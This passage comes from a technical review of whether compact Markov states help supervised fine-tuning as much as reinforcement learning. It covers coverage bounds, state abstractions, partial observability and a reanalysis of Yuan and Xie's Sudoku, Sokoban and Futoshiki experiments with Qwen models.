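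The penalty comes from counting tables that behave identically. Nearly all of the 1,023 entries are for histories that the expert never produces, and two tables that differ only in those entries produce the same run. From a fixed start, the history tables can produce only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different sequences of ten actions. We can apply the argument about spoiled runs to those sequences instead of the tables, which reduces the 709 to 6.9, the same as for positions. If the start and the effects of each move are fixed and the expert is deterministic, the learner needs correct entries for only H histories.

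Even 6.9 is pessimistic here. One demonstration is enough because every run of this expert is the same, although the bound exceeds 1 for a single demonstration and so guarantees nothing. The demonstration contains ten training pairs. In one format, each pair links a position to its correct action, and in the other, each pair links the list of earlier actions to the next one. A learner that stores either set opens the lock every time, whereas a random attempt succeeds with probability 1 in 1,024.

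The Q-learners that Yuan and Xie trained on this lock succeeded in one format and failed in the other, at least partly because a visible position guides the search. The imitator doesn't need to search, so the format makes no difference to it. The lock is therefore a clear example of a compact state helping imitation less than reinforcement learning, but density ratios don't explain the difference because they are the same in both formats.

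The tie between formats depends on the fixed start. Suppose each run begins at a random position from 1 to 10, and the history format includes that starting position, as Yuan and Xie's action-sequence input does. A demonstration that begins at position 4 shows the correct actions for positions 4 to 10. A learner that stores positions can now open the lock from any of those seven starts. A learner that stores histories can open it only from position 4, because a run that begins at position 5 is a new input from its first step. The table gives the probability that a new start is one the learner cannot yet handle:

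| Demonstrations | Stores positions | Stores histories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 90% |
| 5 | 12% | 59% |
| 10 | 5% | 35% |
| 20 | 1% | 12% |

To bring this below 5%, the first learner needs ten demonstrations and the second needs 29. The compact state helps because it pools demonstrations that began differently but later passed through the same situation. This saving doesn't depend on exploration, so SFT can benefit from it too.

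Sudoku allows the same pooling when one puzzle is a partly solved version of another. If a demonstration that starts from the emptier board passes through the fuller one, it also shows how to solve the fuller one. But if every puzzle comes from a different completed grid, no two correct demonstrations share a board, and a lookup table gains nothing from storing boards. Any remaining benefit must come from how a neural network generalises between similar boards, which counting the policies in a finite set does not measure.

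### Fixed data do not remove the need for coverage

Yuan and Xie stress that SFT works on fixed offline trajectories. Offline RL also works on fixed data, but it still needs coverage. It uses a record of situations, moves, rewards and next situations to look for the best policy it can find, which may be quite different from the policy that produced the record.

Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, describe such a record by a concentrability coefficient. Let μ(s, a) be the share of the record in which move a occurs in situation s, and d^π(s, a) the corresponding share when policy π plays. The coefficient C^π is the smallest number for which

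d^π(s, a)/μ(s, a) ≤ C^π for every s and a.

This coefficient is thus the largest density ratio between π and the record. The single-policy coefficient, C\*, is its value for an optimal policy. The uniform coefficient, C, is its largest value over all policies, so keeping C small requires data on bad moves as well as good ones. A record of an optimal expert's runs has C\* = 1, but its C is infinite if some policy makes a move that the expert never makes. If we take each step of the lock separately, random play gives C\* = 1,024 and the expert's runs give C\* = 1.

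Rewards in a fixed record can mislead a learner, as a single choice among several actions with no later consequences shows. Suppose the best action always gives a reward of ½, and each of the others gives 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. The best action makes up about 91% of the record, so C\* is 1.1. A learner that picks the action with the highest average reward will often choose badly, because an action that appears only once, with a reward of 1, has an average of 1. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that for any sample size N of at least 500, there is a problem with C\* at most 1.1 in which this rule loses almost 0.3 on average. An imitator that ignores the rewards and copies the most common action has an expected loss of at most about e^(−0.55N), which is effectively zero at N = 500.

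Offline RL can avoid the trap by being pessimistic. The method that Rashidinejad and colleagues analyse subtracts a penalty from each average, and the penalty is larger for actions with fewer samples. For one-step decisions in S ≥ 2 different situations, its error is at most of the order of

√(S(C\* − 1)/N) + S/N,

ignoring logarithms, and no method has a better worst case. With 100 situations and 10,000 samples, and leaving out the constants, this comes to 0.01 for pure expert data and 0.11 when C\* is 2. The first term, which shrinks only like 1/√N, vanishes when C\* = 1, and what remains is the rate for imitation.

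In the single choice above, the most common action may not be the best one once C\* exceeds 2. Imitation can then fail completely, while the pessimistic learner still improves with more data. Imitation avoids the coverage requirement because a good policy produced its data, not because the data was fixed in advance. Not all RL needs the "expansive coverage" of Yuan and Xie's explanation either. The pessimistic method needs data only on the actions of one good policy, which is far less than data on everything.

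### Training on good answers builds model coverage

So far this concerns data coverage. SFT also affects model coverage, and *The Coverage Principle* analyses how. It defines a coverage profile,

Cov_N = P[π_D(y | x)/π̂(y | x) ≥ N],

where π_D is the distribution that the training responses y come from and π̂ is the trained model. This is the share of training-type responses to which the model gives at most 1/N of the probability they have in the data. If the share is small, drawing about N responses and keeping the best does nearly as well as the data would.

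The main theorem bounds the profile for a model that maximises likelihood on n examples, provided that the set of candidate models contains π_D. For a finite set Π the bound is of the order of

log|Π|/(n·log N) + [log M_N + log(1/δ)]/n.

M_N is a much coarser count of the models, in which two models count as the same if their probabilities for every response agree to within a small fixed power of N. Neither term contains the length of the response. But the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which the training loss tracks, can be as large as H/(4n), even for a model with one adjustable parameter.

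KL divergence can be infinite even when coverage is good. Suppose one response has probability 0.001 and does not appear among 500 examples, which happens about 61% of the time. Maximum likelihood then gives it probability zero, which makes the KL divergence infinite, but the model fails to cover only 0.1% of what the data distribution produces. The proof uses the fact that each training example a model fails to cover lowers its log-likelihood by at least log N relative to the true distribution. A model with many such examples therefore cannot maximise likelihood.

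This makes SFT useful before RL. The model that solves a certain Sudoku once in 200 attempts has no success in 96% of its groups of eight. Suppose that SFT on an expert who always solves the puzzle brings Cov_20 down to 0.1 on it. The model then gives at least a twentieth of the expert's probability to runs that make up 90% of the expert's play, so it must succeed at least 4.5% of the time. The share of groups with no success falls to 69% or less, which gives RL much more to learn from before it has explored anything new.

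This works only if the training data contains good answers. If only 10% of the responses in the data are correct, a share ε of uncovered responses can become an error of 10ε. The theorem also applies to the exact maximiser of the likelihood, which ordinary training may not reach. *The Coverage Principle* shows that a single pass of plain stochastic gradient descent can leave an uncovered share that grows with sequence length, and that rescaling the gradients removes this growth. In its graph-reasoning experiment, coverage sometimes got worse during training while the KL divergence kept improving.

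### Experts who vary their play

The 1/n rate holds for deterministic experts. An expert that acts randomly would disagree even with an independent copy of itself, so the chance of disagreement no longer measures how well the learner imitates it. Foster, Block and Misra obtain a different bound for this case, with a leading term of order √(σ²·log(|Π|/δ)/n). Halving that term takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many, and they prove this slower rate is unavoidable in general, even for learners that can query the expert.

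An expert's randomness slows imitation only if it affects the result. The quantity σ² measures this effect by adding up, over the run, how much the expert's random choices change its expected reward. It is never larger than the variance of the total reward. An expert that fills the cells of a Sudoku in a random order but always solves it has σ² = 0, so the faster rate still holds up to a logarithmic factor. An expert that solves the puzzle half the time can have σ² as large as ¼.

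The bound still assumes that Π contains the expert's policy, including its random habits. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) studies questions with several right answers and drops that assumption. It assumes only that the rule determining which answers are correct belongs to a small known set, and the demonstrator may choose among correct answers in any way. Natural methods based on maximum likelihood fail in this setting, but a different learner succeeds with a number of demonstrations that grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate rules. In Sudoku, the rules for a correct entry are simple, but a person's reasons for filling one cell before another may not be, and part of SFT's training goes toward learning those reasons.

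### Experts that the model cannot copy

The situation changes more sharply when the model cannot represent the expert at all, for instance because it is much smaller. In *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026) tested models that could represent the expert and models that could not. They used three mathematical tasks: Countdown, which asks for an arithmetic expression that hits a target number, and the GSM8K and DeepScaleR problem sets. They first trained a model with GRPO to serve as the expert. Starting from the same base model, SFT on the expert's answers matched the expert on all three tasks. On-policy distillation was neither more accurate nor faster than SFT.

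SFT did much worse with outside experts. It fell well short of both the ground-truth solutions used as the expert for Countdown and the expert for GSM8K, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a far larger model that solves over 95% of the problems. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the student can represent the expert. But an expert made from the student's own base model probably also writes in a way familiar to the student, so the experiment doesn't fully separate what a model can represent from what it can learn easily.

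Their theorem isolates the first of these, and it brings a density ratio back into imitation. Let π\* be the best policy the student can represent. The coefficient is the largest value of π\*(y | x)/π_E(y | x), which compares how often the best student would give a response with how often the expert gives it. Zhang and colleagues construct problems in which every method that learns only from the expert's demonstrations has a shortfall of at least the order of

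min{1, coefficient × log|Π|/n}.

In these problems, the expert and the best student are both always right, but the expert nearly always gives a correct answer that the student cannot produce. If the correct answer that the student could learn appears in only one of every 100 demonstrations, the student needs about 100 times as many demonstrations. The horizon is one, so accumulated mistakes are not the cause. A small model may have the same difficulty if it can reach the solution only by working through many steps and the expert skips them.

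A student can also do well without resembling its expert. Zhang and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1-0528 with an 8-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from it. Their success rates on two years of AIME competition problems differed by 5.5 percentage points, while the share of responses containing the word "wait" differed by 29 points. A guarantee that depends on matching the expert's whole distribution would greatly understate how well this student performs.

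Misspecification does more harm when sequences are long. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) gives examples with sequences of H tokens in which the best available model has a squared Hellinger distance of at most ε² from the expert, but next-token training selects a model whose squared distance is of order ε²H. If the best squared distance is 0.001 and the sequence has 500 tokens, the selected model's squared distance can be of order 0.5, a quarter of the maximum. This growth with sequence length affects every objective that adds up a separate loss for each token. A method that compares distributions over whole sequences avoids it in principle, but requires solving an optimisation problem that is impractical to solve.

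One of the causes that Rohatgi and colleagues mention applies to removing the history. If the expert's moves depend on the full history and the model is given only the present state, the model cannot represent the expert. A compact state can then worsen the guarantee even as it shrinks the set of policies, because the set no longer contains the expert's policy.

Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, consider a learner that can represent the expert's value function (the expected reward after each move) but perhaps not the expert's policy. They prove that without stronger assumptions, any method that uses only recorded expert runs needs an amount of data that grows with the number of states or with the complexity of the expert's policy class. Their algorithm, OVI, queries the expert on the learner's own runs and avoids this requirement. In control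 tasks with an expert network of width 64, OVI outperformed behaviour cloning and DAgger by the most when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's.

For lookup tables, the number of states appeared only in an upper bound, which was too pessimistic for histories. In Viano and colleagues' result, it appears in a lower bound, so having more states does make imitation harder on at least some problems. A representation with fewer states might therefore help an imitator for reasons unrelated to RL.

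### The expert's own exploration

These guarantees for imitation all compare the learner with the expert, while Yuan and Xie's RL bounds compare it with an optimal policy. If the expert solves 60% of the puzzles, a perfect copy also solves 60%, and that is enough to satisfy the theorem of Foster, Block and Misra. Imitation needs less coverage partly because it aims for a level of performance that the expert has already reached, which may be below optimal.

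Someone also had to find the demonstrations. For the lock, that search can be far shorter if the searcher sees its position, so the compact state still saves a great deal of work for whoever produces the demonstrations. When a model has to generate its own training examples by sampling and keeping the successes, the same developer has to do both the search and the training.

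## Theory: what a state must contain for imitation and for reinforcement learning

The imitation guarantees mostly assume that the learner's input contains enough information to reproduce the expert's choices. A compact Markov state contains more than an imitator needs, because it serves three purposes, and SFT, GRPO and value-based methods such as Q-learning do not all rely on the same ones.

### Three jobs

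One use of a state is prediction. *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (Allen, Kirtland and colleagues, 2024) calls a representation z Markovian if knowing the entire past would not improve predictions of the reward and the next z made from the current z and action. Here z can come from the environment or be a note that the agent writes for itself.

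A Markov state also permits bootstrapping, which means estimating a state's value from the estimated value of a later state. After a move that earns reward r and leads from z to z′, the algorithm TD(0) shifts its estimate V(z) towards r + V(z′). Q-learning does the same with a separate estimate for every action. Both can update during a run, whereas Monte Carlo methods average the total rewards of complete runs and so must wait until each run ends.

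A compact state merges histories, so what a learner finds out after one order of moves applies to every other order that leads to the same board.

A state can do some of these jobs but not others. A full Sudoku history contains enough information to predict what follows and support bootstrapping, but using it as the state keeps every history separate. Using the label "three cells filled" would merge many histories, but it leaves out too much to predict what follows.

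| Method | What the input must determine | Does it bootstrap? | What merging histories offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | The expert's next action | No | Fewer demonstrations needed |
| GRPO | A good next action | No | Less noise from the reward at the end |
| Q-learning | The value of each action | Yes | Less noise, and later estimates shared between runs |

### What an imitator needs to see

Let x_h be the learner's input before move h. If the expert's probabilities for the next move depend only on x_h, the learner can copy them exactly, and its runs then have the same distribution as the expert's. x_h need not predict the reward or x_{h+1}. For example, an expert that always fills the first blank cell, reading from the top left, has at most 81 × 9 = 729 possible moves, each a combination of cell and digit. A label that identifies the next move is therefore enough to copy this expert on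 any 9×9 Sudoku. The current label gives very little information about the next one, so it is far from being a Markov state.

It is also useless in practice, because anyone who can compute the label has already worked out the move. So a very small state may be enough for imitation only because it shifts the work to whoever computes the state.

### Merging states by what they have in common

Li, Walsh and Littman (2006) classified state abstractions, which are rules for treating several states as one, by what the merged states must share. Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, restate the five classes and the main theorems about them:

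| Merged states must share | What Q-learning does on the merged states |
|---|---|
| Rewards and transitions for every action | Converges to an optimal policy |
| The value of each action under every policy | Converges to an optimal policy |
| The value of each action under optimal play | Converges to an optimal policy |
| The best action and its value | May not settle, but its preferred actions are optimal |
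| The best action | Can settle on a suboptimal policy |

Yuan and Xie's compact state belongs in the first row. The 729-value label belongs in the last.

The looser rules can greatly reduce the number of states. Walsh and colleagues describe a grid world whose states consist of two coordinates, a colour and a counter. The colour and the counter each have d possible values, so the number of states is of order d². Keeping the optimal value of every action requires only the coordinates and the colour, which reduces the number to order d. Keeping the best action and its value requires only the coordinates, and keeping the best action alone requires a single coordinate, so in both cases the number of states does not depend on d.

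Merging states that share a best action always leaves an optimal policy that the merged states can represent, but Q-learning may not find it. *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables* (Jong and Stone, 2005) gives a small example in which each run has two moves, and each move follows a solid or a dashed arrow. At the first move, the solid arrow gives a reward of 0 and leads to a good state, while the dashed arrow gives 1 and leads to a poor state. In the good state, both arrows give 3. In the poor state, solid gives 0 and dashed gives 1. Choosing solid and then dashed earns the highest possible total, 3. Dashed is a best choice in both the good and the poor state, so the last rule in the table allows us to merge them.

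If the merged state has value v, Q-learning values the first move at 0 + v for solid and 1 + v for dashed. It therefore chooses dashed whatever v is, and ends up with a total of 2.

A method that scores complete runs avoids this mistake. Even if the second move is random, runs that begin with solid earn 3 and runs that begin with dashed earn 1.5 on average. An imitator also succeeds, because demonstrations of solid and then dashed show one correct move for each input. Walsh and colleagues note that policy search, which adjusts the policy directly, may still work on states merged this way.

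An abstraction that preserves *an* optimal action can still be inadequate for imitation, because an imitator must copy a particular expert's choices. Suppose the expert breaks the tie in the good state by taking the solid arrow, and half the demonstrations begin in the good state and half in the poor one. If the imitator cannot distinguish the two states, its examples for the merged state are half solid and half dashed. If it copies that mixture, it earns 0.5 on average in the poor state instead of 1.

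Bootstrapping can work without the full Markov property. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that Q-learning can converge when states group histories by the optimal values of their actions, even if those states do not form a Markov process. Such abstractions can be much more compact than Markov ones.

### Later estimates and whole-run rewards

Hidden information can cause the same failure as a bad merge. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) discusses an example in which two situations both lead, without a payoff, to a third that always looks the same but covers two hidden states. An agent that came from the first situation reliably receives a payoff of 2 on its next step, while one that came from the second does not.

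TD(0) gives the first two situations the same value because both lead to the same observation with the same immediate payoff. If they are equally common and the second always ends with a payoff of 0, that value is 1, but the correct values are 2 and 0. Averaging the total payoffs of complete runs from each situation gives the correct values.

GRPO also works from complete runs, and it gives every move in an attempt the same advantage. To see why this doesn't require a Markov input, consider the gradient of the expected reward. The environment's transition probabilities drop out of it, as they do from the SFT loss, which leaves

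∇J = E_π[r(τ) · Σ_h ∇ log π(a_h | x_h)].

The average over many runs gives the direction that most increases the expected reward of a policy with input x_h, whether x_h is a board, a history or a poor summary. GRPO only approximates this formula because it uses clipping and rescaling, but neither introduces an estimate from a later state. *Reinforcement Learning in POMDP's via Direct Gradient Ascent* (Baxter and Bartlett, 2000) describes an algorithm of the same family for partially observed problems, which estimates the gradient of the average reward from a single continuous run.

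The SFT gradient has the same form, but with the expert's runs instead of the model's and a weight of 1 instead of the reward. *RL in Name Only* makes a related argument about language models, whose state is usually the token history. It argues that if every token also gets an equal share of the reward, RL is effectively supervised learning driven by outcomes.

Scoring complete runs does not guarantee that a learner will find the best policy when its input is incomplete. Pendrith and McGarity (1998), in *An Analysis of Direct Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markovian Domains*, proved that the best policies based on observations alone are equilibrium points if the learner uses undiscounted Monte Carlo returns. That guarantee fails with discounting or temporal-difference updates. Even where it holds, it means only that a learner already at such a policy would not gain by changing it, and the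 learner may never reach one. *Learning Policies with External Memory* cites a proof by Littman that finding the best policy without memory is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is likely to exist.

Monte Carlo also needs more data. Suppose two Sudoku runs reach the same board by different moves, and the model solves that board half the time. If one run succeeds and the other fails, Monte Carlo scores their earlier moves 1 and 0, although the difference was luck. With a well-estimated board value, TD(0) gives both sets of moves ½, which is correct. The same averaging gave the wrong answer in the example from Singh and colleagues, but it is right here because the board contains everything that affects the rest of the run.

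Yuan and Xie trained their combination-lock agents with deep Q-learning, which can use such shared estimates. They trained their language models with GRPO, which cannot, so the lock result may overstate how much a compact state helps a language model. In the puzzles, neither SFT nor GRPO bootstraps, and the state-action-sequence input already contains the board, so of the three jobs, only merging can explain why removing the history would help.

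Merging may still help GRPO more than SFT, for a reason unrelated to coverage. A six-move SFT demonstration provides a correct answer for each move, while a GRPO attempt of the same length provides only one reward, which penalises good moves in failed runs and rewards poor ones in successful runs. Merging the histories that lead to the same board averages out some of this noise. SFT has much less of it if the expert is consistent.

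### Four cases

Suppose first that the expert always fills the first blank cell, so its moves depend only on the current board. Leaving out the history then loses no useful information. Omitting it makes no difference to a learner that already copies the expert perfectly, but can help one with limited data. With the history, the learner could instead adopt the rule of filling the next blank *after the previous move*, which fits every demonstration equally well. The two rules differ once the learner makes a mistake. If it fills the first, second and fourth of six blanks, it returns to the third under the board rule, but under the history rule it goes on to the fifth and sixth and leaves the third empty. RL can also do without the history here, since an optimal policy needs no memory when the board is a Markov state.

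An expert may instead follow a plan that the board does not show. Suppose the six blanks form three pairs, which the expert fills one after another. Before the puzzle, it tosses a coin to decide whether to start *every* pair with the left or the right cell. After each completed pair, the board is the same under both plans, so a learner that sees only the board has to start each new pair at random. It therefore gives each of the expert's two orders a probability of 1/8 instead of 1/2. The squared Hellinger distance between the expert's and the learner's distributions over runs is 1, half the maximum, but the learner still solves every puzzle.

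More generally, hiding the expert's plan from the learner does not lower the average reward if the visible state is Markov and includes the number of moves left. Suppose that, at each step and in each state, the learner chooses each action as often as the expert does there, averaged over the expert's plans. Both start with the same distribution of states. If their state distributions agree at step h, they take each action in each state equally often at that step. The next state depends only on the current state and action, so their state distributions also agree at step h + 1. Their expected rewards are therefore equal at every step. With enough data and a flexible enough model, SFT on the current state learns these average frequencies.

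The previous section's warning about experts who use their history therefore applies to guarantees based on copying the expert's runs, not necessarily to reward. Ignoring history can still hurt the learner when data is limited, because choices that the history would have explained look random. If those choices affect the result, the learner may face the slower rate for random experts. The number of moves left also matters. In a corridor with an exit at each end, an expert might pick one exit and walk straight to it. A learner that sees only its position may turn around on the way and miss a deadline that the expert always meets.

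Leaving out the history does serious harm when the remaining input omits part of the state. Singh and colleagues give an example with two states that look identical. Action A is correct in one and action B in the other. The correct action gives a reward of R and moves the agent to the other state, while the wrong one gives −R and leaves it where it is. An expert that sees the state alternates between A and B and earns R at every step. An imitator that sees only the shared appearance copies A and B equally often and earns 0 on average. If the input also includes the previous action, the imitator can learn to alternate. It may guess wrong at the first step, but it earns R at every later one. Scoring whole runs does not replace the missing information, because no fixed policy that sees only the appearance averages more than 0 over a long run.

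A state can also stop being sufficient when the task changes. If the combination in Yuan and Xie's lock is fixed, the position is a Markov state, and the network can learn the combination during training. If each run has a new random combination, the combination becomes a hidden part of the state, and the agent's evidence about it is the record of failed actions. An agent that keeps this record can open any ten-step lock within 65 steps. An agent that sees only its position and follows a fixed policy can do no better than guess, which takes 2,046 steps on average. RL therefore needs the history in this task. The history is of little use to an imitator whose expert already knows each combination, because the demonstrations contain no searching to copy.

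In the fourth case, a summary replaces the history and drops something the agent will need later, which harms both SFT and RL. Allen and colleagues use a T-shaped maze in which the colour of the starting square (blue or red) determines the correct turn at the junction. The corridor squares all look the same. Without the colour in its summary, the agent can still move correctly along the corridor, but it has to guess at the junction. With ten corridor moves and one turn, average accuracy per move falls only to about 95%, while the success rate falls to 50%.

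What a state must contain also depends on whether the agent can look the information up again. Jong and Stone tested a simulated taxi whose best action doesn't depend on the passenger's destination until the passenger is on board. The taxi can ignore the destination until then, because the environment continues to supply it. If the taxi's own notes were the only record, they would have to include the destination from the start. So even for imitation, a summary that carries information forward has to preserve what the expert's later actions depend on, as well as what determines the next action.

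### Why compression does not ensure a Markov state

Yuan and Xie argue that shortening a long context does not necessarily produce a Markov state, because existing summarisers do not ensure that histories with the same summary have the same probabilities for what follows. A summariser that has not learned how actions change the environment may also fail to work out the current state from a list of actions. The policy then still has to learn which of exponentially many histories are equivalent.

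A summary can fail by giving different situations the same description, as in the maze, or by describing the same situation differently depending on the history that led to it, for example by listing a Sudoku's moves in the order they were made. The second kind may contain all the necessary information, but it loses some or all of the benefit of merging. Shortening the text does not by itself prevent either failure.

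However, Yuan and Xie's condition is stricter than good play requires, so a summary that fails it may still work well for a particular method. Even Q-learning can succeed when merged states share only the optimal values of their actions (third row of the classification). SFT and GRPO can use some summaries that are looser still.

Some of the states Yuan and Xie suggest may also omit things the agent has learned. For debugging code, they propose a snapshot of the current code together with the relevant logs, which determines what the code will do. But if the agent tries a repair, sees it fail and reverses it, the code returns to its earlier state. Unless the logs still include the failed attempt, the agent has no record of it and may try the same repair again.

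RL can train a model to write better summaries. Yuan and Xie cite Markovian Thinker, a method that divides a model's reasoning into chunks of fixed size. During RL, the model learns to end each chunk with text that lets it continue after the earlier reasoning is removed. A reward for the whole run can reinforce a useful summary even if the benefit comes many steps later. SFT can also teach this if the demonstrations include good summaries, but demonstrations of actions alone may not teach the model what to write down.

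Allen and colleagues detect missing information without access to the hidden state with the λ-discrepancy, the difference between two value estimates that rely to different degrees on later estimates. At the extremes, these are TD(0) and the Monte Carlo average. Suppose the agent in the maze always goes up at the junction, which is correct after blue but not after red, and a wrong turn earns a reward of 0. The Monte Carlo estimate is 1 for the blue start and 0 for the red start, while the TD(0) estimate is ½ for both. Allen and colleagues prove that the discrepancy is zero in every fully observed Markov problem and almost always nonzero in a broad class of partly observed ones.

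They also trained agents with memory to reduce the discrepancy between two value networks. These agents often did significantly better than otherwise similar agents with one value network, and never did worse. GRPO has no value network, so using this method to check a language model's summaries would require training value estimates in addition to the policy.

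## Puzzle experiments comparing board states with move histories

A Sudoku board shows everything needed to choose the next move, and a program can print it after every move. Yuan and Xie used three puzzles of this kind to measure how much a language model gains from seeing the current board and how much from no longer seeing the old moves. On average, both gains were smaller under SFT than under RL. It is harder to tell whether coverage is the reason, because the SFT-only models also trained on several times as many demonstrations as the RL models did before RL began.

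### The puzzles and the training

In the training puzzles, each 9×9 Sudoku has six blanks. Futoshiki uses a 5×5 grid in which every row and column must contain the numbers 1 to 5, and signs between some neighbouring cells show which number is larger. Eight to ten cells are blank. In Sokoban, a worker pushes boxes onto marked squares of a 9×9 board. The worker cannot pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. The shortest solutions take six to ten moves.

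A list of moves is much harder to use in Sokoban than in Sudoku or Futoshiki. In those two puzzles, a move consists of a cell and a number, so a model can recover the board by copying each number into its cell. A Sokoban move is only a direction, so a model has to replay the whole list to know where the worker and the boxes are.

Yuan and Xie trained two open models, Qwen3-4B (about four billion parameters) and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct (about three billion), separately for each puzzle and input format. They first used a short SFT warm-up to teach the model the rules and answer format. They then used RL, specifically GRPO, to train it on 10,000 puzzles for Sudoku or 6,000 for each of the other two puzzle types, rewarding it only for solving the puzzle. In separate runs, they used SFT alone, with more examples.

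The models had to output the next move without any written reasoning. When Qwen3-4B was allowed to reason, it tended to write out predictions of future boards and solve the whole puzzle, which would have made the formats harder to compare. But the restriction probably increases the benefit of seeing the board, since a model that can write can reconstruct the board itself.

During RL, the real puzzle environment updated the board. At test time, a separate copy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct predicted the next board from the current board and a move, after training on between 91,000 and 174,000 examples per puzzle. The action-sequence models got no comparable training in how moves change the board, so part of the gain from seeing the board comes from this separately trained model. Its prediction errors seem to have had little effect on scores. With true boards, the state-action-sequence version of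 Qwen3-4B scored 89.1% on Sudoku, 58.2% on Sokoban and 44.2% on Futoshiki, within about two points of its scores with predicted boards.

### Splitting the Markov model's lead

Each test set contained 100 puzzles, and each model attempted every puzzle 128 times. Avg@128 is the percentage of all attempts that succeeded. Pass@128 is the percentage of puzzles that the model solved at least once. The table gives Avg@128 on puzzles as hard as those in training.

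| Model and puzzle | RL: action-sequence | RL: state-action-sequence | RL: Markov | SFT: action-sequence | SFT: state-action-sequence | SFT: Markov |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, Sudoku | 93.5 | 91.1 | 97.1 | 76.0 | 70.4 | 82.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, Sokoban | 2.3 | 57.4 | 76.1 | 2.2 | 53.6 | 56.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, Futoshiki | 0.1 | 44.4 | 75.0 | 57.9 | 61.0 | 62.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Sudoku | 0.0 | 83.0 | 86.0 | 48.0 | 62.0 | 51.3 |
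| Qwen2.5-3B, Sokoban | 1.0 | 43.6 | 89.7 | 5.3 | 35.7 | 52.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Futoshiki | 61.3 | 67.4 | 79.8 | 12.4 | 50.3 | 36.6 |

The Markov model outscores the action-sequence model in all twelve comparisons. Its lead equals the gain from seeing the board (state-action-sequence score minus action-sequence score) plus the gain from dropping the history (Markov score minus state-action-sequence score).

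| Model and puzzle | Seeing the board, RL | Seeing the board, SFT | Dropping the history, RL | Dropping the history, SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, Sudoku | −2.4 | −5.6 | 6.0 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, Sokoban | 55.1 | 51.4 | 18.7 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, Futoshiki | 44.3 | 3.1 | 30.6 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Sudoku | 83.0 | 14.0 | 3.0 | −10.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Sokoban | 42.6 | 30.4 | 46.1 | 16.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Futoshiki | 6.1 | 37.9 | 12.4 | −13.7 |
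| Mean | 38.1 | 21.9 | 19.5 | 1.4 |

The average total lead shrinks from 57.6 points under RL to 23.3 under SFT. The average gain from seeing the board falls by 16 points and the gain from dropping the history by 18, but more than half of the board gain remains under SFT, compared with almost none of the history gain. This agrees with the narrower reading of Yuan and Xie's claim, which concerns only the history.

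Results vary widely between puzzles, which the averages do not show. With Qwen3-4B on Futoshiki, the Markov model's total lead falls from 74.9 points under RL to 4.6 under SFT. On Sokoban it falls only from 73.8 to 54.0, and 51.4 of those 54.0 points come from seeing the board. A model imitating a Sokoban expert still needs to know where the boxes are, and without the board it must work this out by replaying the moves, even when it is trained on demonstrations.

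Dropping the history helps in all six cases under RL, by 3.0 to 46.1 points. Under SFT, its effect ranges from a loss of 13.7 points to a gain of 16.8. The SFT changes average 9.6 points in absolute value, so their mean is small mainly because gains and losses cancel. The coverage explanation predicts a smaller gain under SFT, but it doesn't account for Qwen2.5-3B doing better with the history on Sudoku and Futoshiki. The old moves may have helped it follow the demonstrator's order of play, or the result may be due to chance.

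Sudoku with Qwen3-4B is the only case in which dropping the history raises the success rate by more percentage points under SFT than under RL. Relative to the starting failure rate, however, the improvement is still larger under RL, where failures fall by about two thirds, from 8.9% to 2.9%, compared with about two fifths under SFT, from 29.6% to 17.6%. Comparing percentage points across the two methods can mislead because a model that already succeeds nine times out of ten has few points left to gain.

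The pattern is similar on puzzles harder than those in training. The harder Sudokus have ten blanks, the harder Futoshikis have 12 to 14, and the harder Sokobans need at least 12 to 14 moves. Showing the model the board adds an average of 21.2 points under RL and 5.9 under SFT, while dropping the history adds an average of 13.8 points under RL and 1.8 under SFT. The RL gain from dropping the history again varies widely, from −0.7 points for Qwen2.5-3B on Sudoku to 46.5 for the same model on Sokoban.

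Yuan and Xie report one result per condition, with no repeated seeds or error bars. The 128 attempts make the sample look larger than it is, because a trained model tends to solve a given puzzle almost always or almost never. After RL, for example, the Markov version of Qwen3-4B solved 76.1% of its Sokoban attempts but only 81 of the 100 puzzles at least once. With 100 puzzles, the standard error of a score near 50% can reach five points, not counting variation between training runs. The paper also gives two scores for what appears to be the same action-sequence model, 92.3 in one table and 93.5 in another. Gains of three or six points in a single case therefore mean little. The larger RL gains on Sokoban and Futoshiki are too big to come from the choice of test puzzles, although an unlucky training run could still account for one of them.

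### Starting coverage does not predict the result

If RL needs a model that already finds some solutions, the post-warm-up scores should matter, because they measure model coverage fairly directly. The next table gives Avg@128 after the warm-up, with Pass@128 in brackets.

| Model and puzzle | Action-sequence | State-action-sequence | Markov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, Sudoku | 16.1 (98) | 8.6 (96) | 34.2 (100) |
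| Qwen3-4B, Sokoban | 0.2 (22) | 1.4 (61) | 0.4 (28) |
| Qwen3-4B, Futoshiki | 0.0 (5) | 0.3 (20) | 0.1 (11) |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Sudoku | 0.3 (23) | 22.4 (100) | 20.0 (99) |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Sokoban | 0.5 (37) | 0.6 (41) | 0.2 (14) |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Futoshiki | 6.6 (94) | 16.6 (100) | 8.5 (98) |

Some of the action-sequence failures fit the coverage explanation well. On Sudoku, the action-sequence version of Qwen2.5-3B began RL with a success rate of 0.3%. At that rate, at most 2.4% of its groups of eight attempts can contain a success. It finished RL at 0%. The other two versions began at 20% or more and finished above 80%.

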